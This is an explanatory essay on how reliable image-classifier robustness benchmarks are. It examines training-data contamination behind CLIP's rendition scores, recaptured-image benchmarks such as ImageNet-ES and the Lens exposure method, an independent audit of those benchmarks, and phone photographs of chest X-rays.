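To classify an image, CLIP compares the image's embedding with the embeddings of short texts such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest. It can therefore sort images into ImageNet's classes without training on ImageNet. In the launch announcement, OpenAI's *CLIP*, the company compared a large version of the model with a ResNet-101 that had the same accuracy on ImageNet:

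| Test set | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 (new photographs) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ImageNet-R | 37.7% | 88.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 25.2% | 60.2% |

CLIP's lead was 6 points on new photographs, 35 on sketches and 51 on mixed renditions. Many researchers took scores like these to mean that CLIP could generalise to kinds of image it had not been trained on. Burgert and colleagues provided some independent support for that idea when they found that networks trained with captions came closest to people in the cues they relied on.

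OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million images from the web, where cartoons, logos and clip art are common. If the training data included renditions, ImageNet-R tested the ResNet, but not CLIP, on an unfamiliar kind of image. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was more robust than standard networks mainly on test sets of naturally occurring images, and generally not on the benchmark's other tests. This would fit the same explanation.

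### Removing the closest matches

The simplest form of contamination would be copies of the test images in the training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues looked for such copies in LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images (*Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, 2023). They found near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images there, compared with 0.04% in ImageNet's own training set.

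A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that resembled something in its training data. It correctly classified up to 69% of the sketches that had a duplicate in LAION, and 35% of those that had nothing similar there. This doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, because a typical, clearly drawn sketch may be both widely copied and easy to recognise.

To test this, the researchers retrained CLIP after deleting images from its training data. They started with the 200 million LAION images left after removing duplicates, and added ImageNet's training set. For each test image, they found the most similar image in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was more similar, measuring similarity with the embeddings of an existing CLIP model. The remaining LAION images were no closer to the test set than ImageNet's training images are. The researchers deleted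 8.3 million images for ImageNet-Sketch and 5.7 million for ImageNet-R, but fewer than 400,000 for each of the four test sets of photographs.

Accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch and from 72.9% to 69.5% on ImageNet-R. Removing the matches for ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R about as much as removing the matches for ImageNet-R did, presumably because the two test sets share drawings.

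To judge whether 44.8% is high, the researchers used a measure called effective robustness. Networks trained on ImageNet follow a regular pattern, in which accuracy on ImageNet predicts accuracy on another test set. Write $\beta(x)$ for the accuracy on the new test set that is usual for an ImageNet-trained network scoring $x$ on ImageNet. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is the amount by which it beats that prediction:

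$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{new}}(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\big).$$

The retrained model scored 68.3% on ImageNet. An ImageNet-trained network with that score would usually get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, so the model's effective robustness was about 31 points even without the close matches.

That is good evidence that near-copies explain little of CLIP's lead, but much weaker evidence about domain contamination, where the training data include the general kind of image that a test is supposed to treat as unseen. A LAION sketch of a teapot would usually remain after the deletion if no test image looked like it, and it could still help the model learn how people draw. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledged that sketches of other objects had stayed in the training data.

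### Sorting LAION by texture

For *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, much of the same team tried to remove every kind of rendition. They needed a rule for what counts as a rendition and a program that could recognise renditions among 200 million images.

The rule classifies images by texture, regardless of how they were made, so "natural" is close to "photographic" but not identical to it. A detailed computer-generated picture of a car counts as natural, and a photograph of a cartoon printed on a bedsheet counts as a rendition. Photographs with watermarks or lettering are natural. A third category, "ambiguous", covers images that mix the two or fit neither, such as a tattoo with much of the hand visible or a sculpture surrounded by real objects, as well as pictures so blurred that little texture remains.

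One researcher labelled 19,000 random LAION images at 750–1,000 an hour, correcting a rough classifier's suggestions. Two colleagues later relabelled 3,000 of these, and the majority label matched the original for 93% of them. The team then trained several classifiers on 13,000 of the images, and chose one to detect natural images and another to detect renditions.

Each classifier accepted an image only if its confidence was above a threshold, set so that 98% of its acceptances on a validation set were correct. This threshold was so strict that, on separate test images, the natural classifier found only 44% of the natural images and the rendition classifier found only 41% of the renditions. Applying the classifiers to LAION produced two training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The other 64% of LAION went into neither.

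The classifiers also detected clear renditions in the version of LAION from which the 2023 experiment had removed close matches to all six test sets. These renditions made up at least 6.4% of the images, or about 12 million, which is roughly three quarters of the clear renditions in the original dataset.

The test sets needed cleaning too. Of 1,000 ImageNet-R images that the team labelled by hand, 859 were renditions, 22 were natural and 119 were ambiguous. The problem was worse in DomainNet, a collection of 345 classes in six styles, where 101 of 1,000 "paintings" were natural images. A model that recognises only photographs classifies some of these correctly, which raises its score. The team ran the strict classifiers on every test set and kept only clear examples, which cut ImageNet-R from 30,000 images to 15,847.

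### Accuracy without renditions

They trained CLIP models from scratch on LAION-Natural and on other sets of the same size. In two of these, they replaced some of the natural images with images from LAION-Rendition. A third was a random sample of LAION. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets, five of them natural and seven made up of renditions:

| Training set of 57 million images | Clear renditions in it | Natural tests | Rendition tests |
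|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | almost none | 39.72% | 17.81% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million swapped | 13 million | 38.97% | 40.78% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million swapped | 16 million | 38.58% | 42.07% |
| Random sample of LAION | about 5 to 8 million | 36.99% | 39.58% |

Swapping in 16 million renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by about one point. On the original, uncleaned test sets, the model trained on LAION-Natural scored 21.98% on renditions, about 4 points more than on the cleaned ones, because images that didn't belong in those test sets inflated its score.

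The researchers also repeated the comparison with smaller training sets. For each size, they divided the accuracy of the model trained on natural images by that of a model trained on equally many random LAION images. They call this ratio relative corrected accuracy. A value of 1 means that training on natural images alone made no difference. For the largest models, the averages in the table give

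$$\frac{17.81}{39.58} \approx 0.45 \ \text{ on renditions}, \qquad \frac{39.72}{36.99} \approx 1.07 \ \text{ on natural images}.$$

On most of the individual rendition test sets, the ratio was around 0.4, and it hardly changed between 4 million and 57 million training images.

The team also measured effective robustness, because a ratio can't show how the models compare with ordinary ImageNet classifiers. On ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R, CLIP trained on LAION-Natural came much closer to the line for ImageNet-trained networks than other CLIP models did. On natural test sets such as ObjectNet, which has photographs of household objects in unusual positions, it stayed as far above the line as models trained on unfiltered LAION. Removing renditions from the training data took away much of CLIP's advantage on renditions but not its advantage on unfamiliar photographs, so the advantage on photographs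 must have another cause.

Enough renditions in ImageNet's own training set could have made the line too high. To check, the team removed ImageNet images that did not look natural and retrained a ResNet-50 on the rest. Its accuracy barely changed on any of the test sets.

### How far the result extends

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* says in its abstract that training on web-scale data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new kinds of image. Its experiments support a milder claim, also made in the paper, that renditions in CLIP's training data contribute substantially to its performance on renditions.

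An accuracy of 17.81% is far above chance. The test sets have between 200 and about 1,000 classes, so guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. Photographs evidently teach CLIP something about drawings. Part of the accuracy may come from renditions the filter missed, since even a 2% error rate would leave over a million non-natural images in LAION-Natural. If so, the true effect of removing renditions is larger than measured.

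A random sample of LAION contains many ambiguous images, such as tattoos, collages and sculptures, and LAION-Natural doesn't, so the ratio of 0.45 reflects the loss of these images as well as drawings. The swapped sets are better evidence because they differ from LAION-Natural only in the clear renditions that replaced natural images. They show an effect of about the same size. The random sample did almost as well as the swapped sets with far fewer clear renditions, which may mean that ambiguous images are useful too, or that the first few million renditions provide most of the benefit.

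The researchers did not control which objects appeared in each set. Some of the test classes may be more common in LAION-Rendition than in LAION-Natural, and more training examples of those classes would help a model, whatever their style. But then accuracy on natural images should probably have risen too, and it fell slightly.

The effect of scale is harder to assess because all the CLIP models in these experiments were of one fairly small type, ViT-B/32, and trained on at most 57 million images. OpenAI used 400 million, and a larger network for its best results. The team expects the finding to hold at larger scale because the ratio was stable over a 14-fold range of dataset sizes. They also cite earlier work by Fang and colleagues, who found that CLIP's robustness depends mainly on what its training images are like and hardly on how many there are. If a ratio of 0.4 applied to OpenAI's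 large model, its 88.9% on ImageNet-R would drop to about 36%, almost exactly what the ResNet-101 scored. Nobody can check this extrapolation with LAION-400M, because the strict filter finds only 57 million natural images there.

Even without any clear renditions, very large collections of photographs might also contain enough odd cases, such as toys, shadows and road signs, to teach a model about drawings. The experiments, which used up to 57 million images, showed no sign of this. Adding more natural images raised accuracy on renditions, but adding a much smaller number of renditions also raised it.

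### How many renditions to include

The team varied the proportion of renditions in the training set while keeping its total size fixed, then combined accuracy on natural images and accuracy on renditions into one overall measure. Their account of the best mixture is inconsistent. The figure caption puts it at one to three renditions for every natural image, while the main text puts it at one to three natural images for every rendition, so only an even split fits both.

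The published averages don't settle the question. The overall measure is the distance from the origin on a graph with the two accuracies as its axes, so it can be calculated from the table above:

$$\sqrt{38.97^2 + 40.78^2} \approx 56.4, \qquad \sqrt{38.58^2 + 42.07^2} \approx 57.1.$$

The first value is for the mixture with 13 million renditions and the second is for the one with 16 million. Overall performance was therefore still rising at 16 million renditions and 41 million natural images, a ratio of about 1 to 2.6, and the best ratio could be anywhere above that. The measure also weights drawings and photographs equally, so a developer who expects mostly photographs should use fewer renditions than the number that maximizes it.

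In another experiment, the team added renditions to fixed-size training sets of natural images. The more natural images a model trained on, the fewer renditions it needed to reach a given accuracy on renditions. This suggests that features learned from photographs help a model recognize renditions once it has also trained on some of them.

### Sketches of some objects but not others

Removing all renditions at once can't show which of them matter. A model might recognise a sketch of a lion better after training on sketches of lions, sketches of other things, or cartoons and paintings of lions. In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities by controlling both the styles and the objects in the training data.

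They used DomainNet, which has clip art, infographics, paintings, quick doodles and sketches as well as photographs. They set aside 15 of its 345 classes for testing, including lion, pizza and traffic light, and kept the other 330 for training in the tested style. Every CLIP model trained on a base set of mostly natural images that covered all the classes. The researchers then added different renditions, keeping the sizes of the training sets similar, and tested each model on renditions of the 15 classes. The model had to choose among all 345 names. These are the averages over three runs:

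| Renditions added to the natural images | Clip art | Infographics | Paintings | Doodles | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 11.8% | 34.1% | 0.8% | 19.5% |
| All styles except the one tested | 27.4% | 13.6% | 33.8% | 4.8% | 30.1% |
| Only the tested style, without the 15 classes | 17.1% | 10.8% | 31.4% | 2.0% | 19.2% |
| All styles, but none of the 15 classes in the tested style | 27.6% | 12.7% | 34.6% | 1.7% | 28.1% |
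| All styles and all classes | 36.6% | 18.8% | 41.8% | 51.5% | 44.3% |

Training on other styles helped models recognize sketches and clip art. A model that had never trained on DomainNet's sketches improved from 19.5% to 30.1% on them when it trained on the other renditions, which closed about two fifths of the gap to the model trained on everything. Most of this gain came from clip art and paintings, while infographics and doodles helped little or did slight harm. Other styles did not improve results on paintings, perhaps because many paintings are already detailed enough to resemble photographs.

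Adding sketches of the other 330 classes didn't improve accuracy, which was 19.2% with them and 19.5% without. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. Every sketch in training showed one of those 330 classes, so the model could learn that a sketch is never a lion. A model can use drawing style to rule out classes in the same way that it can use the hospital to predict pneumonia when rates differ between hospitals.

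They tested this by replacing the sketches with others from ImageNet-Sketch that showed objects outside the 345 possible answers, so the style no longer favoured any of the wrong answers. Accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1% with sketches as the only added style, and from 28.1% to 36.9% with all the other styles included. Reaching 36.9% closes 70% of the gap between training on natural images alone and training on the full set. Ordinary classifiers trained on class labels had the same weakness, so it isn't peculiar to CLIP.

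The result may explain why CLIP coped well in the 2023 experiment without close matches to the test images. Its training data still included sketches of other objects, cartoons and paintings of the objects in the test images, and perhaps some less similar sketches of those objects. Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP combined what it had learned from these images, but note that other factors could be involved.

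The main experiments used a base set of only about half a million images. The researchers repeated some of them with CC12M, a set of about 10 million captioned web images. The CC12M model with no added renditions already scored 48.3% on sketches, and adding all the other styles raised this only to 51.2%. The high starting score may be largely due to the size of the set, but the researchers also found that CC12M already contains many sketches and clip art images, so the model had less to learn from the added styles.

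Doodles were the exception throughout. A model trained on doodles of the 330 classes recognised new doodles of those classes 50.7% of the time, but doodles of the other 15 classes only 1.7% of the time. Half the training captions had named the style, as in "a doodle of a cat". To test whether this had led CLIP to treat doodles as a separate subject, the researchers retrained it with neutral captions such as "an image of a cat". Its embeddings of doodles moved closer to those of other images, but accuracy on the 15 classes was still only 0.7%.

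They then compared which of the network's internal units mattered most for each class in each style. Doodles shared fewer of these units with the other styles than those styles shared with each other. Kempf and colleagues infer that the model had learned to process doodles separately, so learning about lions from photographs and paintings did not help it recognize a doodled lion. This evidence is correlational, because they did not test whether changing how much the styles shared would change accuracy.

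## Benchmarks made by photographing screens and prints

ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R vary how objects are depicted. Light and camera settings also change how an object looks, even in photographs, and a classifier in a car or security camera has to handle changes in both. To measure how well it does, researchers need pictures of the same scene under many known combinations of light and settings, which web collections don't provide.

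Photographing real objects in this way is slow. For *SNAP*, Kotseruba and Tsotsos (2025) arranged 100 scenes and photographed each under two lights. Running through the camera's settings took 40–60 minutes for each scene under each light, so covering ten kinds of object took between 130 and 200 hours.

A researcher who photographs a screen doesn't need the physical objects it shows. ImageNet supplies the pictures and labels, and a computer changes the picture between shots without moving anything in the scene. In *ImageNet-sES*, Kim, Baek and Kim (2026) still call recapture costly and hard to scale, and they try to simulate its effects from a small set of real recaptures.

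Every image in a benchmark made by photographing screens or prints is an image of an image, so a classifier's score depends on the screen or print as well as on the light and the camera settings. It can be hard to tell how much each contributes.

### A television in a dark room

Baek and colleagues built ImageNet-ES (for "environment and sensor") in a small dark room with a 55-inch television, two ceiling lamps and a computer-controlled camera. They displayed 2,000 photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, and photographed each one with the lamps on and with them off. Under each lighting condition, they took five shots of every picture on auto exposure. They also took shots with manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture, using 64 combinations for half the pictures and 27 for the other half, the test set. This produced 202,000 images.

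They then tested eleven classifiers on the test set. These are five of the results:

| Classifier | Original pictures | Auto exposure | Average over manual settings | Best manual setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0% | 60.1% | 65.6% | 89.0% |
| OpenCLIP-h (a large open version of CLIP) | 94.7% | 79.1% | 77.6% | 94.7% |
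| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

EfficientNet-B0 with the best manual setting was more accurate than OpenCLIP-h with auto exposure, although OpenCLIP-h is about 120 times larger. Baek and colleagues concluded that research may have overemphasised better models and neglected better input. In their view, auto exposure suits human taste, which differs from what a classifier needs. Some of the best settings produced pictures so light that a person would struggle to make out the object.

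The table also shows roughly how much the screen alone lowers scores. With the best setting, the eleven classifiers scored 0 to 6 points lower than on the original files, so a sharp television and a well-chosen exposure preserved most of the information the classifiers use.

The poor results for auto exposure are surprising, because the average over the manual settings is such a low bar. Photographers measure exposure in stops, where each stop doubles or halves the light recorded. For an aperture number $N$, an exposure time of $t$ seconds and an ISO setting $S$, the exposure value is

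$$\text{EV} = \log_2 \frac{N^2}{t} - \log_2 \frac{S}{100},$$

and a higher value means a darker picture of the same scene. The 27 manual settings run from f/5.0, a quarter of a second and ISO 16,000 (EV −0.7) to f/16, a thousandth of a second and ISO 250 (EV 16.6). That is a range of 17 stops, or a factor of more than 100,000 in light. At most ten of the 27 settings lie within two stops of any one exposure, so the average must include many pictures that are nearly black or nearly white. Yet for eight of the eleven classifiers, auto exposure did worse than this average. Perhaps classifiers really do prefer unusual exposures, or perhaps the camera's automatic settings did not suit a glowing screen in a dark room.

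Baek and colleagues also used recaptures for training. They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet pictures, then again with half of the pictures replaced by recaptures from the 64-setting half of the dataset. Accuracy on the test recaptures rose from 49.6% to 55.8%. Training with strong digital distortions did not improve accuracy on recaptures (49.1%), although it raised accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of digitally corrupted images, from 51.0% to 57.4%. A network may learn something from real changes in light and camera settings that it doesn't learn from digital distortions. But the training and test recaptures came from the same screen and camera, so the network may also have adapted to those.

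Another experiment tested five programs that flag images unlike a classifier's training data. ViM was the best of them at spotting objects of unfamiliar kinds, but one of the two worst at flagging recaptures that the classifier would get wrong. A much older method that relies on the classifier's own confidence did better.

### Choosing an exposure by confidence

Baek and colleagues acknowledged that a television emits light, whereas most objects only reflect it, and suggested photographing real objects or prints. For the follow-up, *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (2025), Baek, Han and colleagues printed the 1,000 test pictures at 600 dots per inch on A4 sheets of PVC, which resists creasing and reflects little light. They fixed each sheet to a board with magnets, 28 cm from the camera, and photographed it under six lighting conditions that varied in strength and direction. In each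 condition they used the same 27 manual settings and five automatic shots as before, producing the 192,000 images of ImageNet-ES-Diverse.

They built this dataset to test Lens, a method for choosing camera settings. Lens photographs a scene with several settings, runs the classifier on every photograph and keeps the one with the most confident answer. If $x_p$ is the photograph taken with setting $p$, and $P(c \mid x_p)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to class $c$, then Lens chooses

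$$\hat{p} = \arg\max_{p}\, \max_{c}\, P(c \mid x_p).$$

This requires no labels and no further training. It relies on confident answers being right more often than less confident ones, which was true of the ImageNet-ES pictures the researchers checked. When they replaced confidence with scores from four methods for detecting unfamiliar images, accuracy was 20.7 points lower on average.

The researchers tested twelve classifiers, which averaged 90.7% on the original pictures:

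| How the exposure was chosen | Screen (ImageNet-ES) | Prints (ImageNet-ES-Diverse) |
|---|---|---|
| At random from the 27 manual settings | 65.6% | 21.4% |
| Auto exposure | 59.8% | 34.2% |
| One fixed setting for both datasets, chosen with hindsight | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Lens | 85.6% | 59.8% |
| Best setting for each picture, chosen with hindsight | 95.4% | 77.3% |

Lens beat auto exposure by about 26 points on both datasets. It also beat the best fixed setting, but on the screen this was partly because that setting had to suit both a television and a print. The earlier paper searched for the best setting for the television alone, and the setting it found beat Lens by one to four points for all eleven classifiers that appear in both papers. Finding that setting requires labelled pictures, but it only has to be done once, since the television and camera stay the same.

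The last row overestimates what better exposure control could achieve, because it counts a picture as correct if the classifier is right on any of its 27 photographs. Random guessing among 200 classes would be right at least once in 27 tries for about 13% of pictures.

The two columns show the same 1,000 pictures, so the differences between them come from the medium and the lighting. Lens scored 26 points lower on prints than on the screen, a drop as large as its gain over auto exposure. The two media also need different exposures. Taking all 27 photographs takes 2.41 seconds, so the researchers tried a version of Lens that used only the 18 quickest, which take 0.16 seconds. With this version, EfficientNet-B0 was as accurate as before on the screen, but its accuracy on the prints fell from 39.6% to 31.4%, probably because a print reflects too little light for most of the fast shutter speeds.

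### What a recapture leaves in the file

Research on detecting recaptured images, much of it intended to prevent fraud, suggests how screens and prints alter a picture besides changing its brightness. Besides moiré and colour shifts, *Domain Generalized Recaptured Screen Image Identification Using SWIN Transformer* (Mehta, Sagar and Kumari, 2024) lists softer edges, higher contrast and extra noise among the traces that detectors look for. Edges soften even when the second camera focuses correctly, because its lens is imperfect. Contrast rises because the screen and the camera each apply a tone curve.

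Photographing a screen or print also changes fine texture. Some of the most successful detectors of such photographs use local binary patterns, which describe texture at the smallest scale by recording whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours. Classifiers also use texture at this scale, such as that of fur, feathers and fabric, to recognise objects.

It's unclear which trace matters most. Sood and colleagues describe a detector that caught more than 99% of recaptures using only two measurements of edge sharpness. But Mehta and colleagues cite another study in which colour and contrast were the most useful features and blur was less convincing. This probably depends on the devices, since researchers tested the edge method only on LCD screens under controlled conditions. Detectors also transfer poorly to other screens and cameras. Mehta and colleagues designed theirs to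 address this problem, and it reached an accuracy of about 82% on highly varied images.

In ImageNet-ES, these traces can't act as a shortcut to the label, because pictures of every class went through the same screen and camera. They can still lower accuracy by hiding detail or making the images look unlike the training data. That effect would be a fair part of the test if people planned to use the classifier on photographs of screens or prints, as some doctors do with X-rays, but it is a side effect if the test is meant to measure how well a classifier works in dim light.

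### Twenty prints, photographed four ways

In an audit titled *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks*, Yuan, Khodabandehlou and colleagues (2026) tested how much such side effects matter. They randomly chose 20 of the 1,000 pictures in ImageNet-ES-Diverse, printed them again and photographed the prints under five levels of light, using the benchmark's 27 manual settings and three automatic shots. Otherwise, they varied only print size and zoom.

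The published description of the benchmark does not give the printed size of the pictures, so Yuan and colleagues had to reconstruct it. Their reference version prints each pixel as one dot at 600 dots per inch. Most of the pictures are 500 pixels wide, so they are only 2.1 cm wide on letter paper.

The sizes of the released images support this reconstruction. A 500-pixel-wide picture typically spans 270–310 pixels in the benchmark's photographs, while the one 2,304-pixel-wide picture spans 1,370. The benchmark's makers must therefore have printed pictures with more pixels at a larger size, as in the reference version, rather than scaling them all to fit the page.

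The other three versions enlarged the picture in the photograph. Version (b) used the same small prints but zoomed in from 28 mm to 70 mm. Version (c) used prints 13 cm wide without the zoom, and version (d) used the large prints with the zoom. Yuan and colleagues ran the twelve classifiers from the Lens paper on all four versions and on the released photographs of the same 20 pictures:

| Version | Width in the photograph of a 500-pixel picture | Auto exposure | Lens | Best fixed setting | Random setting |
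|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Small print | about 310 pixels | 53.89% | 52.33% | 55.17% | 31.18% |
| (b) Small print, zoomed | about 840 | 60.94% | 59.50% | 60.50% | 37.35% |
| (c) Large print | about 1,900 | 86.31% | 85.08% | 86.67% | 56.43% |
| (d) Large print, zoomed | 4,100–5,200 | 87.61% | 87.00% | 87.25% | 58.86% |
| Released benchmark | about 290 | 28.43% | 49.03% | 51.46% | 19.79% |

On auto exposure, the larger print raised accuracy by 32 points without the zoom and by 27 with it. Zooming in added 7 points for small prints and 1 for large ones, so much of the detail must have been lost in printing. In version (b), the photograph had more pixels across the picture than the original file, but accuracy was still 25 points lower than in version (c). A colour printer mixes each shade from several dots of a few inks, so one dot isn't enough to reproduce a pixel accurately.

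Print size also changed how the classifiers compared. On auto exposure, DINOv2-g led ResNet-50 by 69 percentage points with small prints (89% against 20%) but by only 24 with large, zoomed ones (95% against 71%). The two versions would therefore lead to very different estimates of how much more robust DINOv2-g is to changes in light, although the light was the same in both.

Lens's average advantage over auto exposure also disappeared in the new versions. On the released photographs, Lens was 20.6 points ahead on average and did better for every classifier. In all four new versions, it was 0.6 to 1.6 points behind on average. These differences are small enough to treat as ties, since each version has 20 pictures under five levels of light, and 1.6 points is fewer than two scenes in a hundred. Lens still did better for EfficientNet-B0 in all four versions and for the plain ResNet-50 in three.

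The choice of pictures doesn't explain why the 20-point lead disappeared. The 20 pictures are somewhat harder than average, but in the released data, Lens's lead on them was similar to its lead on all 1,000.

### Why auto exposure failed on the released photographs

Version (a) was meant to imitate the benchmark, and in some respects it did. Lens and the best fixed setting each scored within 4 points of their results on the released photographs, but auto exposure scored 25 points higher than it had on those photographs. Lens had a large lead on the released benchmark because auto exposure did unusually badly there.

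Yuan and colleagues offer four possible reasons, none of which they could test separately. The first is the quality of the prints and photographs. The released images look blurrier and show less texture than the new ones, which could make them harder to classify and affect the confidence scores that Lens relies on. But a poor print should reduce accuracy at every exposure, and the best fixed setting did nearly as well on the released photographs as in version (a).

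They also suspect the camera's light meter. In the released automatic shots, the picture often looks dark. If it took up only a small part of a frame that was mostly white paper, the camera may have set an exposure that suited the paper and left the picture too dark. Nobody can check this without the original files, because the makers cropped away everything around the picture. Version (a) complicates the explanation, because it also had a small picture on a large white page and auto exposure worked well there. Something else would have to differ too, such as the surface behind the page or how the camera weighs different parts of the frame.

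The third possibility is the lighting, which the two teams did not match. Yuan and colleagues found no clear sign that the benchmark's lighting was hard enough to explain the gap. But settings chosen at random did 11 points worse on the released photographs than in version (a), so lighting may have played some part. In dimmer light, more of the 27 settings would produce pictures that are too dark.

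The cameras also differed. The benchmark's makers used a Canon and Yuan and colleagues used a Sony, and manufacturers differ in how their cameras measure light, choose the ISO and process the image. Auto exposure also did badly in the television experiment, where poor printing can't have been the cause. That experiment used the same Canon, and its recaptured pictures were good enough for classifiers to score nearly as well on them as on the originals. This gives some support to an explanation based on the camera or its meter.

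The makers of the benchmark do not appear to have replied to the audit. Their group had already criticised Lens on other grounds in a workshop paper, *Measurement Plasticity* (Im, Lee and colleagues, 2026). They point out that a classifier can be confident and wrong, so a method that relies only on confidence may choose a misleading photograph. Their alternative picks several photographs whose features inside the network most resemble those of ordinary ImageNet pictures, makes altered copies of each, and takes a vote among the most confident predictions.

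On the printed pictures, this method reached 67.3% with a CLIP model. The paper's best result with Lens was 65.2%, and its best with auto exposure was 41.7%. The comparison with auto exposure has the problem that the audit found, because it uses the same automatic shots. The comparison with Lens is more reliable, since both methods choose from the same 27 manual photographs. But the scenes in this benchmark are ImageNet pictures, which may favour a method that selects photographs that resemble ImageNet.

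### Four real objects

Since all these tests used prints, Yuan and colleagues also photographed scale models of a dog, a frog and two cars. They placed each model against black cloth and lit it from the front, from behind or with weak reflected light. For each model and type of lighting, they tried 288 manual camera settings. The classifiers chose among all 1,000 ImageNet classes, and any breed of dog counted as correct for the dog.

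Auto exposure averaged 62.50% accuracy and Lens 51.39%. Auto exposure did better for eight of the twelve classifiers, Lens did better for two, and they tied for two. This is weak evidence that Lens is worse, because the test had only twelve scenes (four objects under three lights), and the 11-point difference is an average of between one and two scenes per classifier. Lens also had far more photographs to choose from than in the earlier tests, which gave it more chances to pick one that the classifier got wrong with high confidence.

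Yuan and colleagues argue that exposure control still has a lot of potential, because choosing the best setting for each scene with hindsight would have given 97.92%. That figure means very little, however, because it allows 288 tries per scene. ImageNet has 118 dog classes, so a program guessing at random would almost certainly name a dog at least once in 288 tries. It would have about a 97% chance of getting each car right and a 58% chance of getting the frog right. A classifier's answers to photographs of one scene are less independent than random guesses, but the figure is still a poor guide to what a practical method could achieve. Choosing settings with hindsight also gave 79–96% on the prints, where there were only 27 tries and 200 classes, so those results are somewhat better evidence of room for improvement.

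### Exposure and real objects in SNAP

SNAP is a larger test of how exposure affects the recognition of real objects. Kotseruba and Tsotsos photographed objects such as cups, ties, backpacks and keyboards, with two to five of one kind in each scene, on a table covered with grey cloth. They lit the table about as brightly as an overcast day and then about as dimly as twilight, and varied the camera's settings one stop at a time. After discarding pictures that were almost entirely black or white, they had 37,558 images.

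Different camera settings can produce equally bright images. At f/8, for example, 1/30 of a second at ISO 100 and 1/125 of a second at ISO 400 both have an exposure value of about 11. Kotseruba and Tsotsos grouped the images by exposure value and measured how many stops each group was from the camera's automatic choice.

All 23 classifiers did best within two stops of the camera's automatic exposure. Accuracy dropped on both sides of that range, more steeply for dark pictures than for light ones. Within the range, eight of the ten best classifiers did at least as well as on ImageNet. This contradicts the idea that auto exposure is generally unsuitable for classifiers, and it leaves much less room for improvement than the recapture benchmarks suggested. However, Kotseruba and Tsotsos did not test Lens, and their scenes had plain backgrounds and even light, which make it easy for a camera to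 choose a good exposure.

The result also fits the kind of images classifiers are trained on. Kotseruba and Tsotsos examined the metadata of 13 image collections, including ImageNet and LAION-400M. Of the photographs with metadata, 72% were taken with some form of automatic exposure. A classifier trained on such pictures should work well at the exposures that cameras set automatically.

Even when photographs of a scene had the same exposure and looked almost identical, the five best classifiers gave inconsistent answers for nearly 10% of the scenes. Photographs with the same exposure can still differ, because changing the ISO also changes the noise, and changing the aperture affects how much of the scene is in focus. The photographs showed real objects, so screens and prints can't have caused these inconsistencies.

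Real objects, unlike recaptured ImageNet pictures, may be newer than the training data. Many classifiers trained on ImageNet recognised fewer than 30% of the mobile phones in SNAP and often labelled them as iPods. Most of ImageNet's photographs date from before 2009, when a typical phone had buttons or a hinge, and some of its iPod pictures show devices that look like modern phones. A low score on phones in SNAP therefore reflects the age of the training photographs more than light or camera settings.

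## Phone photographs of chest X-rays

A doctor who needs a quick opinion on an X-ray may photograph the screen or print with a phone and send the picture to a colleague over WhatsApp. Kuo, Tsai and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration of deep learning models for abnormality detection in smartphone-captured chest radiograph*, note that Botswana has three radiologists for two million people. Clinicians in remote areas there send printed films to the capital and may wait weeks for a reading. A classifier that worked on phone photographs could help them sooner, without being connected to a hospital's computer system. But developers usually train chest X-ray classifiers on digital files straight from the X-ray machine, not on images of images.

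### Making CheXphoto

Phillips, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2020) built *CheXphoto*, a dataset for measuring how much this matters, from X-rays in Stanford's CheXpert collection. For training, they chose 3,000 patients at random and displayed their 10,507 X-rays one after another on a monitor, while a Nokia 6.1 on a tripod photographed each one. The computer and the phone exchanged messages around every shot to keep each photograph matched to the right label. After every 250 to 500 X-rays, the researchers changed the conditions, such as by moving to another room, closing the blinds or switching the screen from matte to glossy. A physician also photographed 1,000 of the same X-rays by hand with an iPhone 8.

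The test set has 668 X-rays of 500 other patients, again photographed by hand from a monitor. Physical films appear only in the validation set, which includes 200 photographs of films on a light box.

CheXphoto also includes simulated photographs of the 10,507 training X-rays. One version has slightly altered contrast and brightness. The other has a white patch for glare, corners moved inwards by up to 5% to imitate a tilted phone, and faint warped lines that look like moiré but don't simulate the interference that causes it.

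### Ten competition entries

Stanford's researchers had also used CheXpert for a public competition, which had attracted 94 classifiers by November 2019. In *CheXpedition*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2020) ran the ten best available entries on photographs of the test X-rays. The physician who took the photographs kept the lungs centred in the frame but had only five seconds for each picture, to imitate a busy clinic. Some photographs had moiré or glare, and the angle varied slightly.

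The entries' average AUC over five findings was 0.924 on the original files and 0.916 on the photographs. Given one X-ray with a finding and one without it, they ranked the two in the wrong order 7.6% of the time on the original files and 8.4% of the time on the photographs. No entry's AUC changed by more than 0.01.

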